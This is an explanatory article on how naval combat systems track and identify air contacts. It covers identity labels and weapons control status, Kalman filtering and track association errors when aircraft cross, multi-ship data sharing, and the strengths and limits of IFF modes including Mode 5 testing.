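# Automated identification and classification of radar tracks in naval combat systems, and its limits under ambiguous signals

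## What does a warship have to decide about a radar track?

A warship's crew uses a naval combat system, made up of sensors, computers, consoles and weapons, to find the objects around the ship, work out what they are and, if necessary, fire on them. In air defence, the basic unit of this work is the track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. Each track has a number and, in time, an identity. The tracks and labels that a ship displays and shares make up its air picture. Most objects in the picture are usually harmless, such as airliners, helicopters and friendly fighters. The crew has to pick out any attacker, often within minutes, and computers have done a growing share of this sorting since the 1960s.

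Sailors originally plotted radar contacts by hand and passed them between ships by voice, which was slow and took many people. After the Second World War, the Royal Navy built an analogue aid on which operators followed each blip with a joystick, and Canada tried a digital one whose vacuum tubes nearly filled a minesweeper. The US Navy started work on its Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) in 1956 and tested it at sea in 1961. NTDS used transistorised computers to combine reports from several ships and aircraft into one picture, which it shared around the group by radio. Aegis, which followed, automated more of the work. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), its radar detects and tracks targets without an operator's help and can follow more than 100 of them. The Navy put the first version on a test ship in 1973 and commissioned the first Aegis cruiser, USS Ticonderoga,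 in 1983. In Europe, France derived its SENIT systems from NTDS, the Dutch arm of Thales sells its TACTICOS system to navies around the world, and Britain, France and Italy jointly developed the air-defence missile system on their newer destroyers.

### From echo to decision

Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, groups the parts of a combat system by three functions: detect, control and engage. This section concerns control, which covers both identifying the target and deciding whether to shoot. Bath is an engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which advises the Navy on many of these systems.

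When a warship's radar receives an echo from an aircraft 100 nautical miles away, it measures the aircraft's bearing, range and height. At this stage the echo is only a detection, and rain, waves and birds also return echoes. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US manual for air defence, a detection becomes a track once a machine or an operator has evaluated it. The software numbers the track, works out course and speed from successive echoes, and predicts where the next one should fall. It also has to match reports of the same aircraft from other sensors and ships to the right track, which is hard. The track then needs a label. Once it has one, the crew passes the track to other units, judges whether the aircraft is a threat, and either assigns a weapon or fighter to it or warns everyone that a friendly aircraft is coming through.

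The crew makes these decisions in the combat information center (CIC), a dark compartment full of consoles. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, undated course notes from an earlier generation of ships, lists the posts. An air tracker follows the contacts and an identification operator labels them, both under a tracking supervisor who is responsible for the accuracy of the data. An electronic warfare supervisor immediately reports any threatening radar emission to the tactical action officer. The tactical action officer weighs this information, represents the captain in fighting the ship, and usually has authority to release weapons. A weapons coordinator passes the firing order to the missile or gun team.

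Job titles vary between ships and have changed over the years, but the division of labour is still recognisable. Under the *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026), U.S. enlisted specialists maintain the CIC's displays and operate its surveillance radars and identification equipment. *This is the TAO…* (Okerman, 2019) describes the tactical action officer of the carrier USS John C. Stennis at the centre of the room, responsible mainly for the ship's self-defence.

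The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish between the authority to identify a track, the authority to commit against it (for instance, by sending a fighter to intercept), and the authority to engage it. Labelling a track therefore does not by itself launch a fighter or a weapon, and a commander can have the authority to commit without the authority to engage. Regardless of these authorities or the track's label, a captain keeps the right and the duty to respond in self-defence to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

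### What it is, and whose it is

Bath gives a track separate entries for its classification (aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile, debris and so on), its exact type, and its identity as friend or foe. The Joint Chiefs sometimes call the identity label a "classification" as well. Bath's separation is more useful because a crew can get one answer right and another wrong.

A radar track can be an airliner, belong to an enemy, and still pose no threat. Recognizing the airframe does not show who is flying it. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is a modified Boeing 737, and a hostile state can fly 737s too. The Joint Chiefs point out that civilian aircraft, "even those operated by an adversary", may use international air corridors until the proper authority closes the route.

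Fighters pose the opposite problem, because a crew can identify the type correctly and still not know whose aircraft it is. In the 1980s, for example, both the US Navy and Iran flew the F-14. A friendly fighter returning to its carrier also flies fast towards the ships at the centre of the group, much as an attacker would.

Classification also affects who may decide to fire, and how quickly. A sector air defence commander or someone higher normally holds the authority to engage enemy aircraft. For cruise missiles and drones, the Joint Chiefs describe delegating that authority to the lowest level of short-range firing unit. They also advise rules that let a unit fire at a cruise or ballistic missile as soon as it detects one. A unit under direct threat from a missile may normally engage it without first establishing whose it is. If a crew wrongly classifies an aircraft as a missile, the aircraft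 therefore loses much of the protection that identity checks provide.

### The labels and what they permit

Allied ships need to mean the same thing by the same symbol, so NATO (2005) defined a set of standard identities in its agreement STANAG 1241, which it has since replaced with a newer edition. *Fusion of Identification Information from ESM Sensors and Radars Using Dezert–Smarandache Theory* (Pietkiewicz, 2023) uses six of them: friend, assumed friend, neutral, unknown, suspect and hostile. The US Department of Defense's standard for symbols on military displays, *MIL-STD-2525C*, also defines "pending", for a track that has not yet gone through identification.

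The weapons control status, an order that a commander sets for an area and a period, determines what each label permits. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, units may fire only on tracks they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire on anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. The table shows what the first two statuses permit for each label, though the rules of engagement can always narrow these permissions.

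| Label | Meaning | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the track yet | No fire | Fire permitted |
| Unknown | Evaluated, but it fits no other label | No fire | Fire permitted |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, from its characteristics, behaviour or origin | No fire | Doubtful: an assumption is not a positive identification |
| Friend | Belongs to a friendly nation | No fire | No fire |
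| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | No fire | The status alone gives no protection; the rules of engagement and the law of war must |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile | No fire | Fire permitted |
| Hostile | Belongs to an opponent and adds to the threat | Fire permitted | Fire permitted |

Although they look alike in this table, a "pending" track has not yet been evaluated, while an "unknown" track has been evaluated but the evidence was not enough to identify it.

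Pietkiewicz warns that readers can interpret the definitions of these labels differently, and the definitions also vary between standards. In the US symbol standard, an assumed friend is a track assumed to be a friend. In the draft NATO edition that Pietkiewicz quotes, it is a track assumed to be "friend or neutral", which would include a foreign airliner. The definition of "hostile" differs too. The US standard requires an opponent that contributes to the threat, while the NATO draft requires either membership of opposing forces or a threat to friendly ones. Older data links used the label "unknown assumed enemy". Link 16, which US and allied units now use to exchange tracks, changed it to "suspect" and added "neutral". The Joint Chiefs caution that units on a link may not all see the same identity information, and suggest using fewer labels to reduce confusion and friendly fire.

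The way the services grade an air picture also tempts crews to guess. Among the measures that Bath reproduces, identification is "complete" when every track has a label other than unknown and "accurate" when every label is correct. A crew can improve its completeness score by labeling a track on thin evidence, even though "unknown" may be the most accurate label available.

### Why the work goes to computers

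In 1981, two years before the first Aegis cruiser entered service, Phillips's *Battle Group Operations* described how little time ships have to respond to a missile. A missile at Mach 3 covers 100 nautical miles in about three minutes. If the ships detect it at that range, they have those three minutes to establish a track, identify it as a target, evaluate the threat, decide whether to engage, choose a ship to fire and send the order. That ship must then acquire the target with its fire-control radar, compute a trajectory, launch, guide its missile to the intercept, check the result and, if the missile missed, fire again.

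Rough arithmetic shows that little of that time is available for thinking. If the defending missile flies as fast as the attacking one, a crew that launches one minute after detection intercepts the attacker about 33 miles out, with a minute left to check the result and shoot again. A crew that takes two minutes to launch intercepts it about 17 miles out and has 30 seconds left. Phillips's example is also generous in assuming detection at 100 miles. The curve of the earth hides a missile flying five metres above the waves until it is roughly 15 miles from a radar mounted 20 metres up. At Mach 3, that leaves less than half a minute.

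Phillips expected a battle group to run several dozen engagements at once, each with its own sequence of steps. The basic case for automation is that no team of people with voice circuits and grease pencils could keep up.

The case for automation is stronger for computing a trajectory, which has a checkable answer, than for identification, which depends on evidence that may be missing or wrong. A computer can label a track in a fraction of a second, but it has no better evidence than the crew had. The Joint Chiefs say Aegis ships, aircraft carriers and the Patriot missile system can assign identities automatically. They say this cuts workload and saves time when the sky is crowded, but can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and "inadvertent protection for the enemy".

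### Two ways to be wrong

A crew can make two kinds of error. It can fire on a friend or a neutral, as USS Vincennes did in 1988 when it shot down an Iranian airliner. USS Gettysburg made the same kind of error in 2024 when, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), it fired at two US Navy fighters and hit one. A crew can also fail to fire on an attacker. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark never fired at the Iraqi aircraft that hit it with two missiles and killed 37 of its crew.

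The two errors pull against each other because friends and attackers can look alike. Imagine that all the evidence on a track adds up to one score, higher for more threatening, and that the crew fires whenever the score passes a threshold $t$. Then

$$P(\text{fire on a friend}) = P(\text{score} > t \mid \text{friend})$$

$$P(\text{miss an attacker}) = P(\text{score} \le t \mid \text{attacker})$$

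Raising the threshold $t$ makes the crew less likely to fire on a friend but more likely to let an attacker through. As an invented example, suppose friends' scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 and attackers' scores follow one centered on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With $t$ at 1, the crew fires on 16% of friends and lets 16% of attackers through. With $t$ at 2, it fires on about 2% of friends but lets half the attackers through. Only better evidence, which moves the curves apart, lowers both error rates at once. If the attackers' curve were centered on 4, a threshold of 2 would give about 2% for each error.

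Waiting is one way to get better evidence. In the engagement sequence that Bath describes, certainty about a target's identity grows as it comes closer and the sensors collect more measurements. But waiting uses up chances to shoot, and Bath's simplified formula for a raid makes it possible to put a price on them. If each layer of defence kills a target with probability $P_K$, and the ship has $N_L$ layers against $N_T$ attackers, the probability of destroying the whole raid is

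$$P_{RA} = [1-(1-P_K)^{N_L}]^{N_T}$$

If each layer of a ship's defences has a 0.8 probability of killing each attacker, three layers destroy a whole raid of five 96% of the time, two layers 82%, and one layer 33%. A crew that loses the first layer while confirming that the tracks are hostile therefore lowers its chance of destroying the whole raid by 14 percentage points. If it loses the second layer too, the ship will probably be hit. These figures assume that the layers are independent, which is only approximately true of real defences, but losing a layer lowers the chance either way.

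Commanders can change the threshold for firing by order, sometimes without changing any software. A change from weapons tight to weapons free lets the crew fire on any unknown track, which it previously had to spare. Under centralised control, a unit must ask permission for each engagement, which makes it less likely to hit a friendly aircraft. Decentralised control makes it more likely that a unit will engage a hostile aircraft as soon as it comes within range.

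The Joint Chiefs treat the balance as a matter of command judgement. They define combat identification as a characterisation accurate enough to support an engagement decision. A 2023 reissue of the manual changed one word of this definition, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The accuracy required depends on the situation. Against many simultaneous attacks by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to accept less accurate identification and a higher risk of friendly fire so that no attacker reaches its target.

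## How do reports from many sensors become one track?

A track's label is useful only if the track follows one real object. A radar echo does not identify the aircraft that reflected it, so on every sweep the tracking software has to decide which new detection belongs to which existing track. If it decides wrongly, a crew can apply good evidence about one aircraft to a different one.

### The tracking cycle

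*SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) describes the tracking software of a self-defence system for US aircraft carriers. The software performs association, which means deciding which measurements came from which target, and estimation, which means combining those measurements into a position and velocity. In each cycle, it predicts where each track should be, draws a gate around the prediction, associates a detection inside the gate with the track, and updates the track. It starts new tracks from leftover detections and deletes tracks that have gone too long without a detection.

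Suppose, as an invented example, that an aircraft flies straight at a ship at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots), and the radar turns once every four seconds. To keep the arithmetic to one dimension, the example uses only range and treats the speed as known. The last estimate put the aircraft at 60,000 metres, with a standard deviation of 60 metres. The software now predicts 59,000 metres. The pilot may have changed speed a little since the last sweep, so the software adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 80 metres. Variances add, so the prediction has a variance $P = 60^2 + 80^2 = 10{,}000$, or a standard deviation of 100 metres.

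The radar then reports a detection at 59,150 metres. Its own errors have a standard deviation of 50 metres, which gives a variance $R = 2{,}500$. Before using the detection, the software checks whether it could plausibly belong to the track. It squares the gap between the measurement $z$ and the prediction $x_p$ and divides by the combined variance:

$$d^2 = \frac{(z-x_p)^2}{P+R} = \frac{150^2}{12{,}500} = 1.8$$

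This distance is statistical because it measures the gap relative to the error the software expects. If the gate accepts detections up to $d^2 = 9$, or three standard deviations, it extends about 335 metres either side of the prediction, and the detection falls well inside. With more accurate sensors and a combined standard deviation of 50 metres, a detection with the same 150-metre gap would be at the edge of the gate.

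If this is the only detection in the gate, the software associates it with the track and updates the estimate. The usual method is the Kalman filter, which moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction to the measurement:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R} = 0.8, \qquad \hat{x} = x_p + K(z-x_p) = 59{,}120 \text{ m}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)P = 2{,}000$$

The measurement is more accurate than the prediction, so it gets 80% of the weight. The new standard deviation is about 45 metres, smaller than that of either source alone. Real filters do the same with position and velocity in three dimensions, using matrices instead of single numbers.

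If the radar misses the aircraft on the next sweep instead, the software has nothing to update with. It "coasts" the track along its predicted path while the uncertainty grows. Starting from the 100-metre prediction, one missed sweep widens the gate from 335 metres to about 410. A wider gate is more likely to take in something that does not belong there. Thomas and colleagues estimate this risk from the size of the gate $A$, the size of the surrounding region $G$, and the number of contacts $N_C$ in that region on each sweep:

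$$P_{fa} = 1-\left(1-\frac{A}{G}\right)^{N_C}$$

If the gate covers a thousandth of the region, 20 stray contacts give a 2% chance of a false association, and 200 give 18%. The carrier system keeps a quality score for each track. An update in a cluttered area raises the score less than one in a clear area, and a missed detection lowers it. The system will not engage a track automatically until the score passes a threshold.

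The Kalman filter has the smallest error variance of any linear filter if its models of the target's motion and the sensor's noise are accurate, but they are never completely accurate. A filter that assumes constant velocity lags behind a weaving target and can predict that it is flying away when it has already turned back. The next detection may then fall outside the gate, in which case the software extends the old track from predictions alone and starts a second track for the same aircraft.

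Tracks are particularly weak in height because radars measure elevation angle less precisely than range. The filter works out vertical speed from the differences between successive heights, so errors in height also affect vertical speed. If each height is off by about 300 metres, two measurements taken four seconds apart can make an aircraft in level flight appear to climb or dive at 100 metres per second. Thomas and colleagues warn that it can be hard to tell when a climbing target has levelled off or a level one has begun to dive. Their filter averages over more measurements and sets the vertical speed to zero when level flight fits the data. Even so, crews who treat a descent towards the ship as evidence of intent are relying on an estimate.

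Starting a track sooner raises the risk that it is false. Many surveillance systems wait for four contacts in the expected places over seven sweeps. With a radar that sweeps every four seconds, that takes at least 12 seconds, in which a Mach 3 missile covers about 12 kilometres. Requiring only three contacts in five sweeps is quicker but produces more false tracks unless the area is quiet. Some radars can also measure a target's closing speed from the Doppler shift of its echo. The carrier system uses closing speed to start a track from two contacts whose speeds match, or from a single contact that is close and approaching fast.

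*History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) describes a processor that the US Navy added to one of its main air-search radars in the 1980s. In a busy area, one rotation of the antenna produced up to 20 million opportunities for a detection. The processor reduced these to about 4,000 raw hits, then to about 900 contacts, and finally to 140 track updates. It carried as many as 300 tracks at a time, of which about one was false.

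### When two aircraft cross

The cycle is simple as long as each gate contains one detection and each detection lies in one gate. Suppose that a friendly fighter on track A crosses the path of an unidentified aircraft on track B. The software predicts their positions along one line, with A at 0 metres and B at 300 metres, and with the same uncertainties as before. The radar misses one aircraft and reports a single detection at 120 metres.

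The detection is 120 metres from A and 180 metres from B, so $d^2$ is 1.15 for A and 2.59 for B. Both are far below 9, and the detection falls inside both gates. If the errors follow a bell curve, the radar was equally likely to miss either aircraft, and the detection is not clutter, the odds in favour of A are

$$e^{(2.59-1.15)/2} \approx 2 \text{ to } 1$$

The simplest rule gives the detection to the nearest track. Here it would choose A and be wrong about one time in three.

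Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) avoids the choice by updating each track with a probability-weighted sum of all the measurements in its gate (*State Estimation*, 2026). In the example, track A moves 65 metres towards the detection and track B moves 47 metres towards it from the other side. The gap between the tracks shrinks from 300 metres to 188, although there is no evidence that the aircraft have moved closer together. If this continues for several sweeps, the two tracks can merge. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a known fault of the method when aircraft fly close together.

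Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) keeps several possible assignments of reports to tracks over a series of sweeps, then chooses the most probable sequence. However, it tends to place two close tracks further apart than the aircraft are. According to the conference paper *Track Coalescence and Repulsion* (2021), this can make tracks swap aircraft, and the tracks of two crossing targets "bounce" off each other more often than they cross.

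After a bounce, track A follows the unidentified aircraft and track B follows the fighter. This is hard to spot on a display because both tracks are smooth and follow real aircraft, and neither track number has changed. But the unidentified aircraft now has the fighter's "friend" label, and under weapons free the crew may fire on the fighter because it is labeled unknown.

Kropfreiter and colleagues favour a newer method, belief propagation, which efficiently approximates the JPDA sum. The full sum becomes impractical to compute with more than seven targets. In four simulated scenarios, the newer method showed no repulsion and much less merging. This is a good reason to prefer it for close formations, though the simulations do not show how it would perform with a warship's radars. If two aircraft fly together for long enough, no method can tell from their motion alone which is which afterwards.

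### Matching a radio signal to a radar track

Associating reports is harder when they come from different kinds of sensor. Electronic support measures (ESM) are passive receivers that recognise other platforms by their radar and radio emissions. An ESM receiver can sometimes identify a missile's radar seeker from its frequency and pulse pattern, but it measures only the signal's direction, not its range. If the bearing is uncertain by 3 degrees either way, a source 40 nautical miles away could be anywhere across a width of about 4 nautical miles. Any radar track along that bearing, at any range, could be the source.

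*Use of AN/SLQ-32A(V) Electronic Support Data…* (Kochanski and Bredland, 2001) describes how software on a class of US amphibious ships narrows the possible matches between emissions and radar tracks. The software first pairs each emission with every radar track on roughly the same bearing, so one track usually has several candidate pairs. If the receiver has identified the emission as a missile's, the software looks up that missile's speed, flight profile, maximum range and the range at which its seeker switches on, and compares them with the radar track. It then checks whether the bearings of the emission and the track have matched over time. A pair counts as "resolved" if it passes every test and has no competing pair.

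In one example, the receiver reports an emission like that of an Exocet anti-ship missile while an aircraft approaches at 250 knots on the same bearing. The software pairs the two but leaves the match unresolved because an Exocet flies faster than 250 knots. Without this speed check, the software could have assigned a missile's signature to a slow aircraft. The check depends on the intelligence in the ship's threat library, and it would not separate two fast objects on the same bearing.

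The engineers designed this matching mainly to choose a guidance mode for the ship's defensive missile, and they considered the missile's chance of a kill when setting how closely the bearings had to agree. The operators' display joined the bearing line to the track symbol for each resolved pair, which a crew could reasonably take as evidence of what the track was. A threshold that suits choosing a guidance mode does not necessarily suit identifying a track.

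Identification friend or foe (IFF) raises a similar problem. An IFF system sends a radio signal, and a cooperating aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The reply gives both range and bearing, so it is easier to match to a track than an ESM signal, but it can still fall inside both gates when two aircraft are close together. If the software attaches a friendly reply to the wrong track, it may treat the other aircraft as friendly and leave the friendly one without its best protection against attack by its own side.

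Interrogating a target more than once helps identify it. The carrier system that Thomas and colleagues describe interrogates a target again just before engaging it. If time allows, the system interrogates the target at least three times, spaced so that the attempts do not all fall in a period of poor radio reception.

### One aircraft, two ships

Two ships tracking the same aircraft have to agree on its position before they can recognise it as the same one. Lee and colleagues write that in the 1980s, ships and aircraft knew their own positions only to within a few miles, and their radars were often aligned to different norths. A one-degree error in north shifts the reported position of an aircraft 100 nautical miles away by about 1.7 nautical miles. When two ships reported different positions for one aircraft, the shared picture showed two tracks.

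The fix, which crews call gridlock, is to align every unit's coordinates with those of one reference unit. To calculate the correction, the software needs aircraft that both ships are tracking, but it cannot identify matching tracks until it has the correction. The Navy's system solved this by first comparing the two ships' whole patterns of tracks and finding the shift and rotation that made them fit best. This rough alignment was enough to identify shared aircraft, and a Kalman filter then used those aircraft to refine the alignment. The rough method kept running to check that the filter had not drifted.

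Once the pictures lined up, the software merged duplicate tracks. When measured, it matched at least 98% of the tracks it should have, with under 1% false matches. With 200 shared aircraft, a 2% miss rate could still leave about four duplicates. False matches are probably more dangerous, because they hide one of two real aircraft.

### Finished tracks or raw measurements

Ships can share either tracks or radar measurements. On a tactical data link such as Link 16, each ship calculates its own tracks and sends them, including their identities. On the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a US Navy network, ships exchange radar measurements and every ship calculates the tracks from them.

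When several ships track the same aircraft, a link needs a rule for which ship reports it. Under the rules of Link 11, an older link that the Navy long used alongside Link 16, the ship with the best track was supposed to report. In practice, the first ship to report kept reporting until its quality score had fallen by two and another ship's score was two higher. The scores depended on how often a radar updated the track, not on how accurate it was. Lee and colleagues report that Aegis ships, which had the best radar in the group, were often kept from reporting because an older ship had seen the target first. To fix this, the Navy let crews cap the scores of the less capable ships.

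A data link also depends on its radios. In 20 naval operations, Link 11 was reliably connected only 61% of the time on average. The gaps caused ships to create several tracks for one aircraft, even though the same software had worked well ashore. Sending the data on several frequencies at once raised reliable connection to 97%. These figures are decades old and do not apply to Link 16, but any network that shares finished tracks can produce duplicates when reports go missing. Link failures also preceded the USS Gettysburg shootdown.

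*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by staff of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived the network, describes the alternative, in which each ship sends its unfiltered range, bearing and elevation measurements and its IFF replies to all the others. A processor on every ship aligns these with the ship's own coordinates and combines them into one composite track, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors. If one ship's radar loses an aircraft, measurements from the others maintain the track. Every ship also uses the same track number and applies the same identification rules, which one designated unit sets.

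| Fault | Exchanging finished tracks | Merging raw measurements in CEC |
|---|---|---|
| A ship has its position or north wrong | Its tracks do not match those of other ships, so one aircraft appears twice | The error would spoil the composite track itself, so each processor aligns measurements before using them |
| Clocks disagree or data arrive late | A report two seconds out puts a 250 m/s aircraft 500 metres from its true position, possibly outside the gate | Ships transmit to each other at scheduled instants, so a ship with a badly wrong clock could not stay in the network |
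| A connection fails | Other ships lose the reports, coast the track or start a duplicate | The network routes data around the break; a ship that loses every connection has only its own sensors |
| One radar produces false tracks | They can appear in the shared picture as that ship's reports | They can enter every ship's picture, so CEC filters out false tracks more strictly than a single ship needs to |

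CEC units keep their clocks within microseconds of each other so that their antennas can point narrow beams at one another on a timetable that each ship calculates independently. Tracking alone does not require such precision, because an aircraft moves a fraction of a millimetre in that time.

In 1994 the Navy tested CEC on five ships in the crowded airspace off Virginia. Each ship independently built the same picture, and the network kept tracking targets that jamming hid from some of the radars. This account comes from the system's developers and describes early equipment, but the advantage against jamming is plausible because a jammer that blocks one ship's radar may not block another's 30 miles away.

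CEC ships show an identical picture because they run the same calculation on the same data, so their agreement about an aircraft does not help confirm it. The article does not discuss this drawback, which ships that track separately avoid because they provide some check on each other. If the network attaches an IFF reply to the wrong track, every CEC ship will show the same wrong identity.

### How the label ends up on the wrong aircraft

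All these errors happen before any software or operator has judged what a track is. When one aircraft has duplicate tracks, one may have the IFF reply and the "friend" label while the other has neither. A crew may then mistake the second track for an unidentified aircraft flying close to a friendly one.

Merging the duplicates can also cause confusion, because one of the two track numbers disappears. People in the combat information center and on other ships refer to tracks by number, often by voice. Someone who has not noticed the change may ask about the old number and get no answer. If the system has reused that number, they may get an answer about a different aircraft, as happened aboard USS Vincennes. The same can happen when the software drops a track and later picks up the same aircraft under a new number.

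*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) proposes a way for software to record doubt about which object a track is following. For example, the software may have labeled track 1 an adversary and track 2 a civilian aircraft, each with 90% confidence, before the tracks cross so closely that it can no longer tell which is which. Systems have traditionally either marked both as unknown, which discards what the crew had learned, or left both labels in place, each with a 50% chance of being wrong.

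Farrell instead gives both tracks the same entangled identity, in which each track has a 0.5 probability of being either aircraft. The doubt lasts until new evidence clearly belongs to one track, even if the aircraft are soon many miles apart, because distance does not show which aircraft is which. In Farrell's example, a sensor observes track 2 and indicates the civilian type with 90% confidence, which returns that track's probability of being the civilian aircraft to 0.9.

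The same observation also bears on track 1. If track 2 is the civilian, Farrell points out, track 1 must be the adversary, and software can draw this conclusion at once. Farrell's worked numbers stop at the observed track, but ordinary probability gives a value for the other. The chance that track 2 is following the original civilian aircraft rises from 50% to 82%. The chance that track 1 is the adversary is then

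$$0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 \approx 0.76$$

So the deduction is useful but weaker than a direct observation. It also assumes that only two aircraft crossed. If there were three, identifying one would not be enough to tell the other two apart.

To apply this, the software has to record when each track was ambiguous. Farrell uses a track segment graph, which divides every track's history into segments. Two segments join into one when their tracks come too close to tell apart, and split again when the tracks separate. Farrell measures closeness with a statistical distance like the one used for gating, calculated over position and velocity. Tracks become ambiguous when the squared distance falls below 10.6 and separate again only when it exceeds 12.6. The gap between the thresholds stops a pair near the limit from switching repeatedly between the two states.

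The graph also handles evidence that arrives late. Suppose an image taken at minute 70 reaches the ship at minute 150. The software looks up which tracks existed at minute 70 and finds that the image fits only track A. It then works forward and finds that A and B crossed at minute 140, after which it was unclear which was which. The image therefore changes the identity estimate of both tracks, although it shows only one aircraft. Without this history, an operator might attach the image to whichever track is now called A. Farrell warns that a crew unaware of such a crossing could make a "catastrophically erroneous" decision.

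Farrell treats a dropped track similarly. When a new track appears, the software checks whether the lost aircraft could have reached that point in the time available, then whether the identity evidence on the two tracks is consistent. If both tests succeed, it can "stitch" the tracks together, and the new one inherits the old one's history, such as where the aircraft took off. Farrell designed these methods for targeting beyond the horizon, where gaps are long and evidence is scarce, and illustrates them with worked examples but gives no measured error rates. A mistaken stitch would give one aircraft another's history, along with a label that its own behavior doesn't support.

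## What evidence separates friend, neutral and hostile?

Even when the software keeps a track on the right aircraft, position and speed do not show whose aircraft it is. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by a former research office of the US Congress, divides the other evidence into two kinds. Cooperative methods need the target's help, such as a coded reply to a radio signal. They mostly identify friends, because an enemy has no reason to help. Noncooperative methods use the target's shape, emissions or route. Much of the equipment in the study is out of date, but the division is still useful.

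### Radio questions and coded replies

The earliest IFF schemes tried to alter the radar echo. In 1939 the US Navy mounted metal rods on a rotating pole above a destroyer, so the ship's echo grew and shrank in a recognisable pattern. An enemy could easily have copied this, and engineers turned to transponders, which transmit a reply of their own.

A modern ship sends its query in the direction of its radar beam at 1,030 megahertz, and the aircraft's transponder replies at 1,090 megahertz. The form of the query determines which "mode" the transponder replies in.

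| Mode | Users | Content of the reply | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Military | Short numerical codes | Limited, because the codes are unencrypted |
| 3/A | Military and civil | One of 4,096 codes, which air traffic control normally assigns to the flight | Can match a track to a flight plan, but any transponder can send it |
| C | Military and civil | Altitude from the aircraft's own altimeter | Checks the radar's height estimate; says nothing about ownership |
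| S | Mainly civil | A number unique to the aircraft, with other data | Can identify a particular aircraft if the number is genuine |
| 4 and 5 | Military | An encrypted reply | Strong evidence of a friend |

Military Mode 3 and civil Mode A are the same, so a fighter and an airliner can give the same kind of reply. A Mode 3/A code therefore supports a "neutral" label only if other evidence, such as a flight plan, connects the code to a civil flight.

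Encryption protects both the query and the reply. A friendly transponder ignores a query without valid encryption, which makes it harder for an enemy to trick aircraft into revealing themselves. The reply is also hard to forge without the current key. But every unit needs the right key at the right time, and a friend with an outdated key appears not to reply. The Office of Technology Assessment found that some US air defence units in Europe considered the keys so troublesome to handle that they got too little practice with IFF.

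An interrogator may also be unable to read either reply when two aircraft are close together. A Mode 3/A reply lasts about 20 microseconds, so replies from two aircraft on the same bearing overlap at the ship if the aircraft are less than about 3 kilometres apart in range. (The study puts this distance at 6 kilometres, but the extra range delays both the query and the reply, which halves the distance.) Mode S avoids the overlap by addressing one aircraft at a time.

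### Mode 5 and its tests

Mode 5 is the encrypted mode that US and NATO forces have been adopting in place of Mode 4. It delays each reply by a random amount so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not interfere with each other. It also has a "lethal interrogation", a last query before firing that draws a reply even from a friendly transponder in standby.

The US Navy ran an operational test of Mode 5 in October and November 2011. *Mark XIIA IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), says Mode 5 performed significantly better than Mode 4 and that its components met their requirements. Bad weather and problems running the test left too little data to judge the system as a whole. The testers also found short battery life, anti-tamper features that were too easy to trigger, and difficulty loading the cryptographic keys, which are the kinds of faults that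 can leave a friendly aircraft unable to reply.

The more worrying faults were aboard the ships, where Mode 5 was not properly integrated into the Aegis combat system. The testers warned that this "could cause incorrect engagement decisions with potentially severe consequences". The Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network ships use to share radar measurements, also did not reliably pass Mode 5 identities between its parts accurately and on time.

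A larger test followed off the US East Coast in June 2013, in which US and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* lists F-15 and F-16 fighters, Navy E-2C radar aircraft and several helicopters among the platforms whose equipment worked together. Aegis could not join at first because the published instructions for starting its interrogator were wrong. Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system both needed to make better use of the lethal interrogation. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16 because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard.

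The Navy corrected the instructions, and the services planned new software for the other faults, so these results do not describe today's ships. They still show that a radio can receive a good reply that never reaches the crew. The equipment is still changing. D'Urso (2026), in *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration*, reports that a new combined interrogator and transponder was certified in October 2026 and could next be tested aboard the F-16.

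### Why silence proves little

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend because very few other aircraft could send one. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because airliners have no Mode 5 equipment and a friend may have a broken transponder, the wrong key or battle damage.

Suppose a ship is tracking 60 friendly aircraft, 38 airliners and 2 enemy aircraft. If the encrypted IFF mode fails on 5% of the friendly aircraft, 3 of them will not reply. Neither will the airliners or the enemy aircraft, so 43 tracks will be silent, and fewer than 5% of those will be hostile. Even with no airliners in the area, 3 of the 5 silent aircraft would be friendly. If there were 50 enemy aircraft instead of 2, more than half of the silent tracks would be hostile, even though IFF would be working no differently.

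Pilots also switch IFF off deliberately. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so over Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared the transponder would reveal them by replying to a query. Mode 5 can trigger a reply from a transponder on standby, which should help, but only if the transponder has power and the ship uses the function.

How a crew treats an aircraft that doesn't identify itself depends on what the crew is defending. Over a large area with several layers of defence, it can presume that an unknown aircraft is friendly until evidence shows otherwise, since another layer can still stop an attacker. An aircraft carrier is a single, very valuable target. According to the study, defenders during hostilities assumed that an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it showed that it was friendly or at least harmless. Navies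 therefore have a particular need for a reliable way to identify friends, and a broken transponder is especially dangerous near a carrier.

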